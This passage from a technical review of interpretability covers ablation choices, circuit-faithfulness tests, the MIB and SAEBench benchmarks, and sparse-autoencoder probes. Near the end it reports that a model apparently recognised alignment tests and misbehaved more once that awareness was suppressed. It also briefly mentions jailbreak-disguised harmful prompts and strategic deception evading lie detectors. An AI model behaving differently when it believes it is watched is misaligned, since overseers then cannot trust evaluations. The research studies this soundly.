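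Counterfactual patching is popular because a well-matched input causes little spoofing, but Li and Janson point out that researchers have to design matching inputs for each task, which may be impossible for some tasks. The donor input also resembles the original, so it can leave in place information that the ablation was meant to remove. Optimal ablation avoids both problems, but researchers fit its constant to the task, so the constant itself supplies any information that all the task's inputs share.

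### Patching in both directions

With counterfactual patching, a researcher can either damage a normal run or repair a damaged one. Let $x$ be the clean input, $x'$ the corrupted one, and $M$ a number that summarises the output. Inserting corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether the components $S$ are necessary:

$$\text{necessity}(S) = \frac{M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{[S \leftarrow h(x')]}))}{M(f(x)) - M(f(x'))}$$

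Inserting clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient:

$$\text{sufficiency}(S) = \frac{M(f(x'_{[S \leftarrow h(x)]})) - M(f(x'))}{M(f(x)) - M(f(x'))}$$

In the earlier Eiffel Tower example, patching a layer lowered the model's margin for "Paris" over "Rome" from 4 to 1. If the margin on the Colosseum prompt is −4, the layer's necessity is 3/8, or about 0.38. If patching the same layer in the Colosseum run raises the margin from −4 to 2, its sufficiency is 6/8, or 0.75.

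Patching in the two directions identifies different components. In the earlier network that answers correctly whenever A or B is working, A has a sufficiency of 1 and a necessity of 0. If the network needs both A and B, A has a sufficiency of 0 and a necessity of 1. A researcher who patches in only one direction will miss either backup components or components that work only together.

### Two components, ranked in opposite orders

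Suppose a model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". Component A adds 6 to the score of every name on every prompt, because a name should come next. Component B adds 2 to the score of "Mary" when Mary is the right answer and subtracts 2 when John is. Mary and John are each the right answer on half the prompts. When Mary is the right answer, the score for "Mary" is 6 + 2 = 8, and the table shows how far it falls when either component is replaced.

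| Replacement | Drop for A | Drop for B |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 6 | 2 |
| Mean | 0 | 2 |
| Resample, on average | 0 | 2 |
| Patch from a John prompt | 0 | 4 |
| Optimal constant | 0 | 2 |

Zero ablation makes A look three times as important as B, while every other kind makes A look irrelevant. A outputs 6 on every prompt, so replacing its output with its average or its value on another prompt changes nothing. Both results are correct, but they measure different things. A is essential for producing a name at all, but it plays no part in choosing between Mary and John.

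Now suppose the model has a backup for B that is inactive while B is working and adds 1.5 to the right name when B's output is close to 0. Zero and mean ablation both set B to 0 and activate the backup, so the drop for B shrinks from 2 to 0.5. A patch from a John prompt sets B to −2, which resembles normal operation, so the backup stays inactive and the drop remains 4.

Mean ablation also gives the later layers an input they never receive in normal operation. B's output is always 2 or −2, so it never equals its average of 0. A later layer that relies on the sign of B's output could respond to 0 in any way, because training never adjusted its behaviour for that input.

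### The indirect-object circuit under other tests

The Mary and John sentences come from research on the most studied circuit in a language model. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues described a group of attention heads in GPT-2 small that finds the indirect object, the person who receives the apple. They left the circuit intact, replaced every other head's output with its mean over prompts with three unrelated names, and found that 87% of the model's margin for the right name remained.

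Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices behind such a number: how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate whole components or the connections between them, which replacement to use, at which word positions, whether to damage a clean run or repair a corrupted one, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. They compared seven earlier papers and found that no two had made the same six choices. They then varied the test of the indirect-object circuit:

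| Change to the test | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Median well above 100% |
| Resample instead of mean ablation | Lower, clearly so only for whole heads |
| Ablate at every word position | Lower |
| Use more prompts to compute the mean | Higher |
| Use only sentences where the repeated name comes first | Higher |
| Average the percentages instead of the margins | Much higher |

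A score above 100% means the circuit gives the right name a larger margin than the whole model does. Miller and colleagues find the first row especially worrying because Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections at particular positions, and ablating connections at those positions is the test that best matches that claim.

The last row concerns the order of averaging and dividing. Suppose the full model's margins on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's margins are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average margin by the full model's gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Averaging the separate percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 138%. When the full model is nearly undecided on a prompt, the denominator is tiny, which probably explains why some of these prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. Scores also varied widely from prompt to prompt, so an average near 100% can hide a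 circuit that is too strong on some prompts and too weak on others.

Two more circuits scored much higher with mean than with resample ablation. One fills in argument names in Python documentation, and its gap appeared when the researchers ablated connections. The other, in the 2.8-billion-weight Pythia model, recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Part of the sports circuit's gap comes from the replacement activations themselves. Mean-ablating the whole model gives roughly the 33% accuracy expected from guessing. Resampling the whole model gives 0%, because the donor prompt always names an athlete from a different sport and its activations push the model towards a wrong answer. Miller and colleagues note that this doesn't refute the original work on the sports circuit, which aimed only to find where the recall happens.

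Miller and colleagues also tested two tiny transformers whose weights were compiled from a known program, so the true circuit is known. One outputs the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only each character's position, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation removes this information and makes the program fail, so the connection belongs to the circuit under zero ablation, but resample ablation preserves the information, so the connection can be left out under resample ablation. Arthur Conmy and colleagues had earlier scored three automatic circuit-finding methods that used resampling against the zero-ablation circuit, and none fully recovered it. When Miller and colleagues scored them against the resample-ablation circuit, all three got perfect scores.

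They conclude that a circuit cannot be correct for a set of prompts alone, because the ablation partly defines the task. Zero ablation is the right test if the circuit should include the decision to output a name, while mean ablation is better if that decision can be taken for granted. They also recommend testing a circuit in the form in which researchers describe it, so a circuit defined by its connections should be tested by ablating connections.

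### Corrupted prompts and output measures

The same sensitivity appears one step earlier, when researchers patch components one at a time to find a circuit. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares two ways of corrupting the prompt. One adds strong random noise to the numbers that represent the key words, and the other swaps those words for similar ones, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower".

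In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues used noise to argue that GPT-2 XL recalls facts mainly in a band of layers in the first half of the model. Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment on 145 pairs of factual prompts. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 when they used noise, but the peak was two to five times lower and hardly stood out when they swapped words instead. They don't call the original result an illusion, and swapping words gave the sharper peak on some arithmetic tasks in another model.

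On the indirect-object task, a head counted as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. Noise and word swaps detected different sets of heads, and both missed most of the heads that write the answer. All the detected heads belonged to the circuit that Wang and colleagues had described, so the methods differed mainly in which of the circuit's heads they missed. They also gave conflicting results for an early head that helps the model notice the repeated name, which appeared to harm performance under noise.

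Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise breaks the model's normal operation. To check, they looked at the heads that copy the answer. On ordinary prompts, these heads direct 58% of their attention to the right name. After a word swap, they work as usual with the names exchanged. After noise, they split their attention between the two names, with 26% on one and 21% on the other. Restoring the clean activations of the heads that steer these copying heads recovered the full margin after a word swap (1.04 on a scale where 1 is complete recovery), but only 0.49 after noise.

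The choice of output measure also matters. GPT-2 contains harmful heads, which push against the right answer, and measuring probability can miss them. After a word swap, the model gave the original answer a probability of about 0.03. Patching in a harmful head could therefore lower it by at most 0.03, barely enough to count as a detection, and one of the two known harmful heads went undetected. The score margin between two answers has no such floor. It is also unaffected by heads that raise every name's score equally, like component A in the example above.

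Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping words when a suitable swap exists and measuring the margin. They advise patching single layers before patching several together, because windows of three to ten layers produced peaks 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the single-layer effects. They also suggest corrupting different words in turn, because corrupting the second mention of the repeated name missed most of the heads that write the answer, while corrupting the two names in the opening clause found nearly all of them. They only patched clean activations into corrupted runs, so their results don't show how the reverse compares.

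### Patches that open a dormant route

Researchers can also patch a single direction in a layer's activations to support the claim that it represents some property. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can change the output as expected even though the model doesn't use the direction.

A toy layer with three numbers shows how. Let $c$ be 1 for Paris and −1 for Rome, let $d$ be a copy of $c$ that no later layer reads, and let $m$ be 0 on every input. The output is $c + 2m$, so the model uses only $c$. A Paris prompt gives $(d, m) = (1, 0)$ and a Rome prompt gives $(-1, 0)$. Suppose we run the model on the Rome prompt and patch the direction $(1, 1)$ in the $(d, m)$ plane with its value from the Paris prompt. This adds $(1, 1)$ to $(d, m)$, giving $(0, 1)$. The output becomes −1 + 2 = 1, the same as for Paris.

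In this patch, $d$ supplies the information about the city but has no effect on the output, while $m$ affects the output but never carries information. Patching either one alone would have changed nothing, but patching them together makes it look as if the direction carries the city. Makelov and colleagues call $m$'s role a dormant parallel pathway. They argue that a researcher who patches this way needs further evidence that the model uses the direction, but they don't reject the method.

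In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues (2024) argued that the definition of an illusion is too broad, since it can also cover intuitive and desirable explanations, and that the illusions found in real models came from the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. If they are right, finding a dormant component is a reason to look further but does not by itself refute an explanation. The toy example still establishes the narrower point that a successful patch can work through a route the model never uses by itself.

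### Random circuits as a reference

A faithfulness score of 87% is hard to interpret without knowing what other circuits would score. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, built random circuits by following random paths from the model's input to its output until they had collected a chosen number of connections. They then asked whether the proposed circuit $C^*$ is more faithful than at least a share $q$ of these random circuits $C^r$:

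$$P\big(D(C^*) < D(C^r)\big) \ge q$$

where $D$ is the distance between a circuit's performance and the full model's. They used 100 random circuits and $q = 0.9$. With their 5% significance level, a circuit passes if it beats at least 96 of the 100.

The researchers applied this test to four circuits previously found in trained models: the indirect-object circuit, the Python documentation circuit, a circuit that continues repeated sequences, and one that completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The indirect-object and year circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections. The other two were more faithful than random circuits with 30% of the connections.

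A circuit that outperforms random ones may still be far from a full explanation, so Shi and colleagues added three stricter tests. Under equivalence, the circuit and the full model should each outperform the other on about half of the inputs. Under independence, the model's performance without the circuit should be unrelated to its full performance, because nothing relevant should remain. Under minimality, removing any connection from the circuit should affect performance more than removing one from a random path added to it.

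| Circuit | Inputs on which it beats the model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sequences | 3% | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Indirect object | 24% | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Later year | 7% | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Python documentation | 10% | Fails | Fails | Unclear |

The paper is inconsistent about the last entry. The main results list the documentation circuit as minimal, but in the appendix, fewer than half of the circuit's connections differ significantly from the random ones. The researchers could remove about half of the connections in the year circuit, and about a fifth of those in the indirect-object circuit, with little effect on faithfulness. Two circuits compiled from known programs passed every test, which suggests that the standards are strict but can be met.

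A circuit passes the equivalence test if there is no significant difference, and the independence test if there is no significant relation. Less data therefore makes passing easier, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a real problem. The dataset for the repeated-sequence circuit, the only one to pass the independence test, has just 40 text sequences.

A further test compared the damage from ablating the circuit with the damage from ablating random parts of the model. With word swaps, ablating the indirect-object or year circuit did more damage than ablating the entire model, but this did not happen with zero ablation. Spoofing is a plausible explanation, because patching everything from another prompt amounts to a normal run on that prompt, while patching only the circuit leaves the model with two conflicting inputs. Shi and colleagues conclude that damage from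 ablation is not enough to judge a circuit.

### How a benchmark fixes the ablation

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) took a different approach to inconsistent tests by creating a shared benchmark, *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. It covers four tasks (indirect objects, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions) and four language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. The benchmark supplies fixed counterfactual prompts for every prompt and scores all circuits by patching in activations from them. Researchers can submit their methods to public leaderboards that use a private set of test prompts.

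The score for a circuit $C$ is

$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the margin between the answer to the original prompt and the answer to its counterfactual, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component patched. A circuit that does no better than the fully patched model scores 0, and one that matches the full model scores 1.

Circuit-finding methods usually rank connections by importance and keep those above some threshold, so a comparison at one size could depend on the threshold. The benchmark therefore builds circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and combines their scores in two ways:

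$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 F(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - F(C_k)|\,dk$$

Here $C_k$ is the circuit with a share $k$ of the connections. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that perform better, even if they outperform the full model. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures departure from the full model in either direction, so lower is better. Having both metrics resolves the ambiguity in scores above 100%, which are good if the aim is to find the components that help but bad if the aim is to explain what the model does.

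Random circuits scored between 0.68 and 0.75 on CMD. A method that recovers nothing until the whole model is included would score 0.75, so random connections are nearly worthless, and a method should easily beat them at equal size. Yet information flow routes, a published method, scored worse than random circuits in 3 of 11 comparisons. It includes a connection when one component's output resembles the next component's input, without any intervention.

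The best method overall was a version of edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection instead of patching them one by one. Circuits made of whole components did poorly, because including a component means including all its outgoing connections. Patching every connection exactly was the best method on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 but did poorly in the half-billion-weight Qwen 2.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few prompts, since exact patching is slow, and that the effect of removing connections one at a time doesn't predict the effect of removing many together.

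The area measure gives little information about small circuits, because sizes from 10% to 100% of the connections make up 90% of its range. By the benchmark's formula, a method that matches the model perfectly with 1% of the connections has a CMD of about 0.01, and one that needs 10% has about 0.07. The gap looks small next to a random score of 0.75, although the second circuit is ten times larger.

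A separate part of the benchmark tests claims that a model represents a particular variable, such as the carried 1 in addition. Researchers run the model on 17 + 25 and replace the supposed carry variable with its value from 30 + 47, which has no carry. If they have found the variable, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The best method was distributed alignment search, which trains directions to match the variable. Selecting SAE latents did no better than selecting individual activations, and often did worse. No method found a convincing carry variable in Gemma 2 2B. The benchmark didn't test any of the five methods on a randomised model, so the scores don't show how much of the match came from training the directions.

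*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a later competition built on the benchmark, in which combining several methods and discarding components with unstable effects both worked well for finding circuits.

### Whether one ablation is enough

Mueller and colleagues did compare replacement values, but only for finding circuits. They ran edge attribution patching with mean, counterfactual and optimal values, and scored the resulting circuits with counterfactual patching. They also ran the method on InterpBench, a model trained to contain a known circuit, where the score is the AUROC for identifying the true connections. Lower is better in the first three columns, and higher is better in the last.

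| Replacement used to find the circuit | Indirect object, GPT-2 | Indirect object, Qwen 2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen 2.5 | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Counterfactual | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Optimal | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| None (random circuit) | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |

Counterfactual values score best whenever the test also uses counterfactual patching. Mueller and colleagues say they expected this because the search then resembles the evaluation. Measured against the known circuit, counterfactual values come last of the three. This shows that their large advantage in the GPT-2 column comes partly from the similarity between the search and the test. The gap on the known circuit is small and comes from a single model, so it doesn't show that mean ablation is better at finding the true circuit.

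The leaderboard fixes the ablation, so two methods on it can't differ just because their inventors chose different tests, which was the problem Miller and colleagues found in the earlier papers. But a ranking under one kind of ablation may not hold under another, and the leaderboard can't show whether it does. Scoring each submitted circuit a second time with mean ablation would show this, and nobody would need to search for circuits again.

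Comparing several ablations also has limits. In the network that needs only A or B, zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all find that A has no effect. They agree because each removes one component at a time, so adding a fifth replacement value would not help. Agreement is strong evidence only if the methods would probably have disagreed had the claim been false. Researchers therefore learn more from tests with different weaknesses, such as ones that vary the direction of patching, the corrupted words or the number of components ablated together. For activation patching, Lan and colleagues similarly recommend using several sets of prompts and reporting how the outcome varies.

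Conflicting results can both be at least partly right. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study later found that both were partly right and that they could not be compared because they used different methods. In the compiled program that counts "x"s, zero and resample ablation disagree about one connection, and which answer is correct depends on whether the researcher treats knowing a character's position as part of the task.

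## SAEBench and the turn to practical tasks

Between October 2023 and December 2024, researchers released eight SAE designs. They ranked them mainly by how well each one reconstructed a model's activations with a given number of active latents. A common measure of reconstruction is

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

where $H$ is the model's average error in predicting the next token. $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the error in a normal run, $H_0$ the error when zeros replace one layer's activations, and $H^*$ the error when the SAE's reconstruction replaces them. With errors of 2, 12 and 2.5, the SAE recovers 95% of the loss.

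A design can move up this ranking without becoming more useful. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) give the extreme case of an SAE with an infinite dictionary and one active latent at a time. It could have a separate latent for every activation vector the model produces, so it would reconstruct them all perfectly without helping anyone understand the model. By early 2025, experiments suggested that real SAEs had a milder version of this problem.

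### SAE probes against ordinary probes

If latents correspond to concepts, a probe that uses only a few of them should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns, and so should do better than an ordinary probe when data are scarce or flawed. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. They passed the activations of Gemma-2-9B through SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind. They then picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes and trained a linear probe on those. They compared these probes with five standard methods trained directly on the activations, from logistic regression (a linear probe) to small neural networks.

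The comparison simulates a researcher who must choose a method before seeing the final test. For each dataset, Kantamneni and colleagues took the method that scored best on validation data and recorded its AUROC on separate test data, once with only the standard methods available and once with the SAE probes added. They call this the "quiver of arrows" approach, since a new arrow is worth carrying only if the archer hits more with it.

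| Condition | What varied | Effect of SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Up to 1,024 balanced examples | Chosen for 14 of 113 datasets, slightly lower average |
| Little data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Unequal classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half the labels flipped | No gain over logistic regression |
| Shifted test data | 8 datasets with translated or altered text | Often worse than logistic regression |

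In the last two conditions, the validation data don't resemble the test data, so the researchers compared a single SAE probe with logistic regression instead.

For example, the task in one of the shifted datasets was to detect the phrase "living room". One latent did this almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the prompts into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64, because the latent doesn't respond to the French phrase at all. A label such as "mentions of living rooms" would have hidden this limit.

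Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had earlier found that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones, and Kantamneni and colleagues tried to explain the difference. SAE probes that read only the last token of a text beat the ordinary probes on 2.2% of datasets. When the SAE probes could use each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, they won on 19.6%, but the ordinary probes were still reading only the last token. Once the researchers gave the ordinary probes a way to weigh every token, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. In a blog post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team writes that this happened throughout the project, with promising SAE results disappearing when they looked harder for a strong baseline.

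SAEs did have one success, in detecting mislabelled data. A latent that responds to ungrammatical text flagged many sentences that CoLA, a standard set of grammar judgements, labels as grammatical. The majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the CoLA labels they checked. Logistic regression also flagged such sentences, but the single latent was right considerably more often on the mislabelled examples.

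The researchers used layer 20 because the standard methods did best there, which favours those methods. They also narrowed down the SAEs by average test score, which favours the SAE probes. Neither bias seems large enough to change the result. They then compared eight SAE designs on the same datasets. Probes trained on newer designs, which reconstruct activations more accurately, did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

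### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published negative results from a closer study of one task, detecting harmful intent in a user's prompt even when the user disguises it with a jailbreak (text designed to get around a model's refusals). They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B with 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

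A linear probe on the activations had an AUROC above 0.999 on the new prompts. A probe on a single latent could not fit the training data. Probes on about 20 latents fit it and did well on unseen prompts of the same kind, but they were distinctly worse on the new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations. Its AUROC was 0.002 lower on familiar prompts, but 0.048 lower on the new ones. The SAE had discarded information needed for the task.

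The SAEs also helped the researchers find a flaw in the dataset, a benefit that the final scores don't reflect. In an early version, a latent for question marks was among the best detectors because only the harmless prompts contained questions. The researchers removed such differences before the comparison, which also kept the linear probe from learning them. They considered their results too weak to justify a change of course alone, but together with other groups' failures on probing, unlearning and steering, the results led them to give SAE research a lower priority.

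Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher and co-author of SAEBench, disagreed about what such experiments test. He argued that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not give better sparse probes, because classifiers don't necessarily generalise better when they depend on a few concepts. A member of the DeepMind team replied that harmful intent is a concept people need to detect, so if a linear probe finds it and an SAE doesn't, this counts against SAEs whether the fault lies in the SAE or in the idea that the model has such a concept. Marks's objection holds for the claim that latents are the model's own units, which sparse probing can't refute, but the experiment was designed to measure usefulness, and the reply is right about that.

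### Eight measures instead of one

Karvonen and colleagues released SAEBench in December 2024 and published it at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025. The benchmark combines eight measures, including loss recovered, in one set of programs. Running all eight takes about 110 minutes per SAE on one ordinary graphics card, after about two and a half hours of setup.

The automated interpretability test works much as it did for the frozen SAEs. GPT-4o-mini describes 1,000 latents and predicts which of 14 passages activate each one, and the score is its accuracy. Ten of the 14 passages are random, so a model that always predicted no activation would score about 0.71.

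Sparse probing again uses a single latent as a classifier, here on 35 tasks such as identifying a programming language from code. A high score means the SAE has a latent close to a concept people already had in mind.

The unlearning task tests whether an SAE can help remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Karvonen and colleagues find latents that are active on texts about hazardous biology but rarely on Wikipedia, and force them to negative values whenever they activate. They try 16 settings, keep those that preserve over 99% accuracy on unrelated questions, and record the lowest accuracy on the hazardous questions, with lower accuracy indicating a better SAE.

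Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that the researchers have deliberately biased. They train it on biographies where every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman, so it learns gender along with profession. They then set the 20 latents most associated with gender to zero and test the classifier on a balanced set:

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

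$A_{\text{base}}$ is the biased classifier's accuracy, $A_{\text{abl}}$ is its accuracy after the ablation, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained on profession alone. If these are 0.65, 0.80 and 0.95, the ablation has closed half of the gap between $A_{\text{base}}$ and $A_{\text{oracle}}$, so the score is 0.5.

Targeted probe perturbation extends the idea to data without a built-in bias. The researchers train one probe for each class, ablate the latents most relevant to one class, and see which probes get worse. Suppose ablating the "dentist" latents lowers the dentist probe's accuracy by 30 points and that of the other professions' probes by 4 points on average. The difference, 0.26, measures how well the SAE separates dentists from the other professions.

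### How absorption makes a label wrong

Feature absorption is the clearest example of a fault that raised an SAE's place in the old ranking. Suppose an SAE has a latent for "mammal" and one for "pig". Both should be active on a sentence about pigs. But sparsity training penalises each active latent, and the SAE can reduce the penalty by adding the mammal direction to the pig latent and leaving the mammal latent off. The reconstruction is just as good with one fewer active latent, so the SAE moves up the ranking. The latent labelled "mammal" is now active for mammals except pigs, and anyone who uses it to find texts about mammals will unknowingly miss some.

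David Chanin and colleagues, who described the problem in 2024, measured it with spelling, because everyone knows the first letter of every token. In SAEBench's version, Karvonen and colleagues first train an ordinary probe for each letter, which gives a direction $p$ for, say, "starts with S". Next they find the main latents for that letter. They then look for tokens that the probe gets right but where the main latents supply less of the letter signal than the activations contain. For each such token,

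$$\text{absorption} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{abs}} z_i\, f_i \cdot p}{\sum_{i \in \text{abs}} z_i\, f_i \cdot p + \sum_{i \in \text{main}} z_i\, f_i \cdot p}$$

where $z_i$ is a latent's strength, $f_i$ its direction, and "abs" the set of other latents that supply the signal instead. If the main latents contribute 2 on the token "snake" and other latents contribute 6, the absorption is 0.75. All other tokens count as zero. The benchmark reports 1 minus the average, so higher is better.

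Chanin and colleagues had also ablated the suspected latents to see whether the model got worse at spelling. Karvonen and colleagues dropped this step because ablation stops having an effect in later layers, once the model has moved the information to another position. Their version works at every layer, but it no longer tests whether the model uses the absorbing latents. With the published settings, any active latent that points even slightly in the direction of $p$ counts as absorbing, so accidental overlap can also raise the absorption score.

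### How RAVEL scores an edit

The causal editing scores for frozen SAEs come from RAVEL, a test that Jing Huang and colleagues published in 2024. SAEBench uses two kinds of entity: cities (with their country, continent and language) and Nobel laureates (with their country of birth, field and gender).

Karvonen and colleagues train a mask to choose which latent values to copy from "Tokyo" to "Paris". Half of the 7,000 training examples reward the mask for changing the target fact, such as the country, and half reward it for preserving the other facts. On 3,000 new examples, an edit that changes the target fact 80% of the time and preserves the others 90% of the time scores 0.85.

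Making no edit scores about 0.5, so the range of informative scores is narrow. As an upper reference, Karvonen and colleagues trained new directions for this task instead of using an SAE's latents, and reached 0.87. The mask that selects which latents to swap is also learned, with no limit on their number. A high score therefore shows that some set of latents can make the edit, but not that a person reading the labels would have found them.

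### A design that loses on reconstruction

Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs on Gemma-2-2B and the 160-million-weight Pythia, in three dictionary sizes and with about 20 to 1,000 active latents. The most informative result concerns Matryoshka SAEs, which Bart Bussmann and colleagues had proposed in December 2024. A Matryoshka SAE has nested dictionaries, and each smaller one has to reconstruct the activations by itself. This works against absorption because, if the smallest dictionary contains "mammal" but not "pig", it has to use the mammal latent on texts about pigs.

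With 40 to 200 active latents on Gemma-2-2B, the Matryoshka design did worse on reconstruction than TopK and BatchTopK but best on five of the eight measures: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. It beat other designs by 30% to 40% on absorption and spurious correlation removal. A researcher who ranked designs by reconstruction alone would have rejected it.

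Dictionary size gives a second example. When the researchers increased the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, reconstruction and automated interpretability improved for every design. Absorption got worse for all of them, though only slightly for Matryoshka, and most also got worse at removing spurious correlations. The main text says that only Matryoshka gets better at separating concepts as the dictionary grows, but an appendix caption reports an improvement for the original ReLU design as well. Either way, the losses would not have shown up on the old measures alone.

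The best number of active latents also depends on the measure. Automated interpretability scores are often highest with few, while RAVEL and targeted probe perturbation scores are better with more than 400. Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise. They decline to combine the measures into one score because users have different priorities, the scales and noise levels differ, and any choice of weights would be arbitrary. This seems right, although it lets a paper emphasise whichever measures its new design scores best on.

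### What the measures leave out

Several of the eight measures are themselves proxies. Nobody needs an SAE to find the first letter of a word, and Karvonen and colleagues call absorption and sparse probing diagnostic. Automated interpretability has the weaknesses that tests on random models revealed, and Smith and colleagues also object to averaging its scores over latents. An SAE for a layer with 2,304 activations could have 63,000 latents that each detect one pair of adjacent words and 2,304 others that do all the reconstruction. Its average score would be excellent, although nobody could interpret the latents that do the reconstruction. Smith and colleagues recommend weighting each latent by how often it is active.

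Even tasks that look practical can have easy solutions. Karvonen and colleagues developed spurious correlation removal from an earlier experiment on removing gender bias, and Marks points out that deleting gendered words from the biographies also works well in that experiment. An SAE may therefore do well on these biographies just by having latents for words like "she", with no general concept of gender.

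Karvonen and colleagues ran a version of the randomised-model check on their own benchmark, comparing SAEs for a trained and an untrained Pythia model of about a billion weights. The trained model's SAEs did much better on sparse probing and spurious correlation removal, but only slightly better on automated interpretability. On targeted probe perturbation, the untrained model's SAEs scored higher. The researchers caution that this measure isn't suited to comparing different models, because probes on the untrained model start from lower accuracy. That is a fair defence of using it within one model, but the measure still hasn't passed a random-baseline check.

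Sparse probing scores fall in a narrow range, so the chance variation Chanin measured between runs can hide real differences between designs. The unlearning measure uses only the one test set that Gemma-2-2B could answer well enough, and scores at the latest layers tested were close to zero. Matryoshka's advantage in removing spurious correlations did not appear in the small Pythia model. Karvonen and colleagues think this model represents the relevant concepts too weakly to be a fair test, but the result also means a ranking from one model may not hold for another.

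SAEBench's most serious weakness is its choice of baselines. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that simpler methods beat SAEs on several of their tasks, which they kept to cover a wide range of abilities. Their charts include principal component analysis, a much older way of finding directions in data, and they compare sparse probing with a probe on a single raw activation, which scores 0.65. Both are much weaker baselines than the full linear probe that beat SAEs in the experiments of Kantamneni and of Smith. Korznikov and colleagues also found that SAEs whose directions had to stay close to random ones scored nearly as well as trained ones on some of these measures. SynthSAEBench, a later benchmark, uses artificial data whose features are known, unlike those of real models.

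Researchers have used both the SAEs and the measures in SAEBench. Kantamneni and colleagues used its SAEs to compare eight designs, and Korznikov and colleagues tested their frozen SAEs on the kinds of measure it uses. Chanin's study of benchmark noise also covers three of these. Much of this work tests the measures themselves, which is good for a benchmark but doesn't show that SAEBench has changed how people choose an SAE.

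### The case for proxy tasks

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind researchers say they made serious tactical mistakes in 2024 by measuring progress on SAEs with reconstruction and sparsity. Reconstruction error fell, but they didn't know how low it needed to be or what a lower error implied about what SAEs can do. They say they learned far more from tests on probing and unlearning.

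They recommend that a project choose a distant goal and a proxy task that can be measured today and tracks progress towards that goal. They also recommend starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting or a linear probe, and designing something more complex only when these fail. An example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model that showed no misbehaviour on the company's existing alignment tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. The researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from the model's activations, and the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not improve on it.

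Google DeepMind also warns that researchers can optimise a proxy too hard. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions would score well on a test full of them but miss strategic deception. The team still considers SAEs powerful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, but benchmarks of known concepts, including most of SAEBench, can hardly measure that ability.

Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher writing in a personal capacity, defends the aim of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argues that a method chosen because it works today may stop working on future models, and that only people who know why it works will get a warning. He also argues that researchers pursuing full understanding can get feedback, for example by replacing a latent's activations with the values its description predicts and measuring how much worse the model becomes.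 According to Gao, every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest measures of this kind, so there is plenty of room for progress. But researchers can't use a test to choose which method to develop if every method scores zero, and Gao accepts that they need weaker measures in the meantime.

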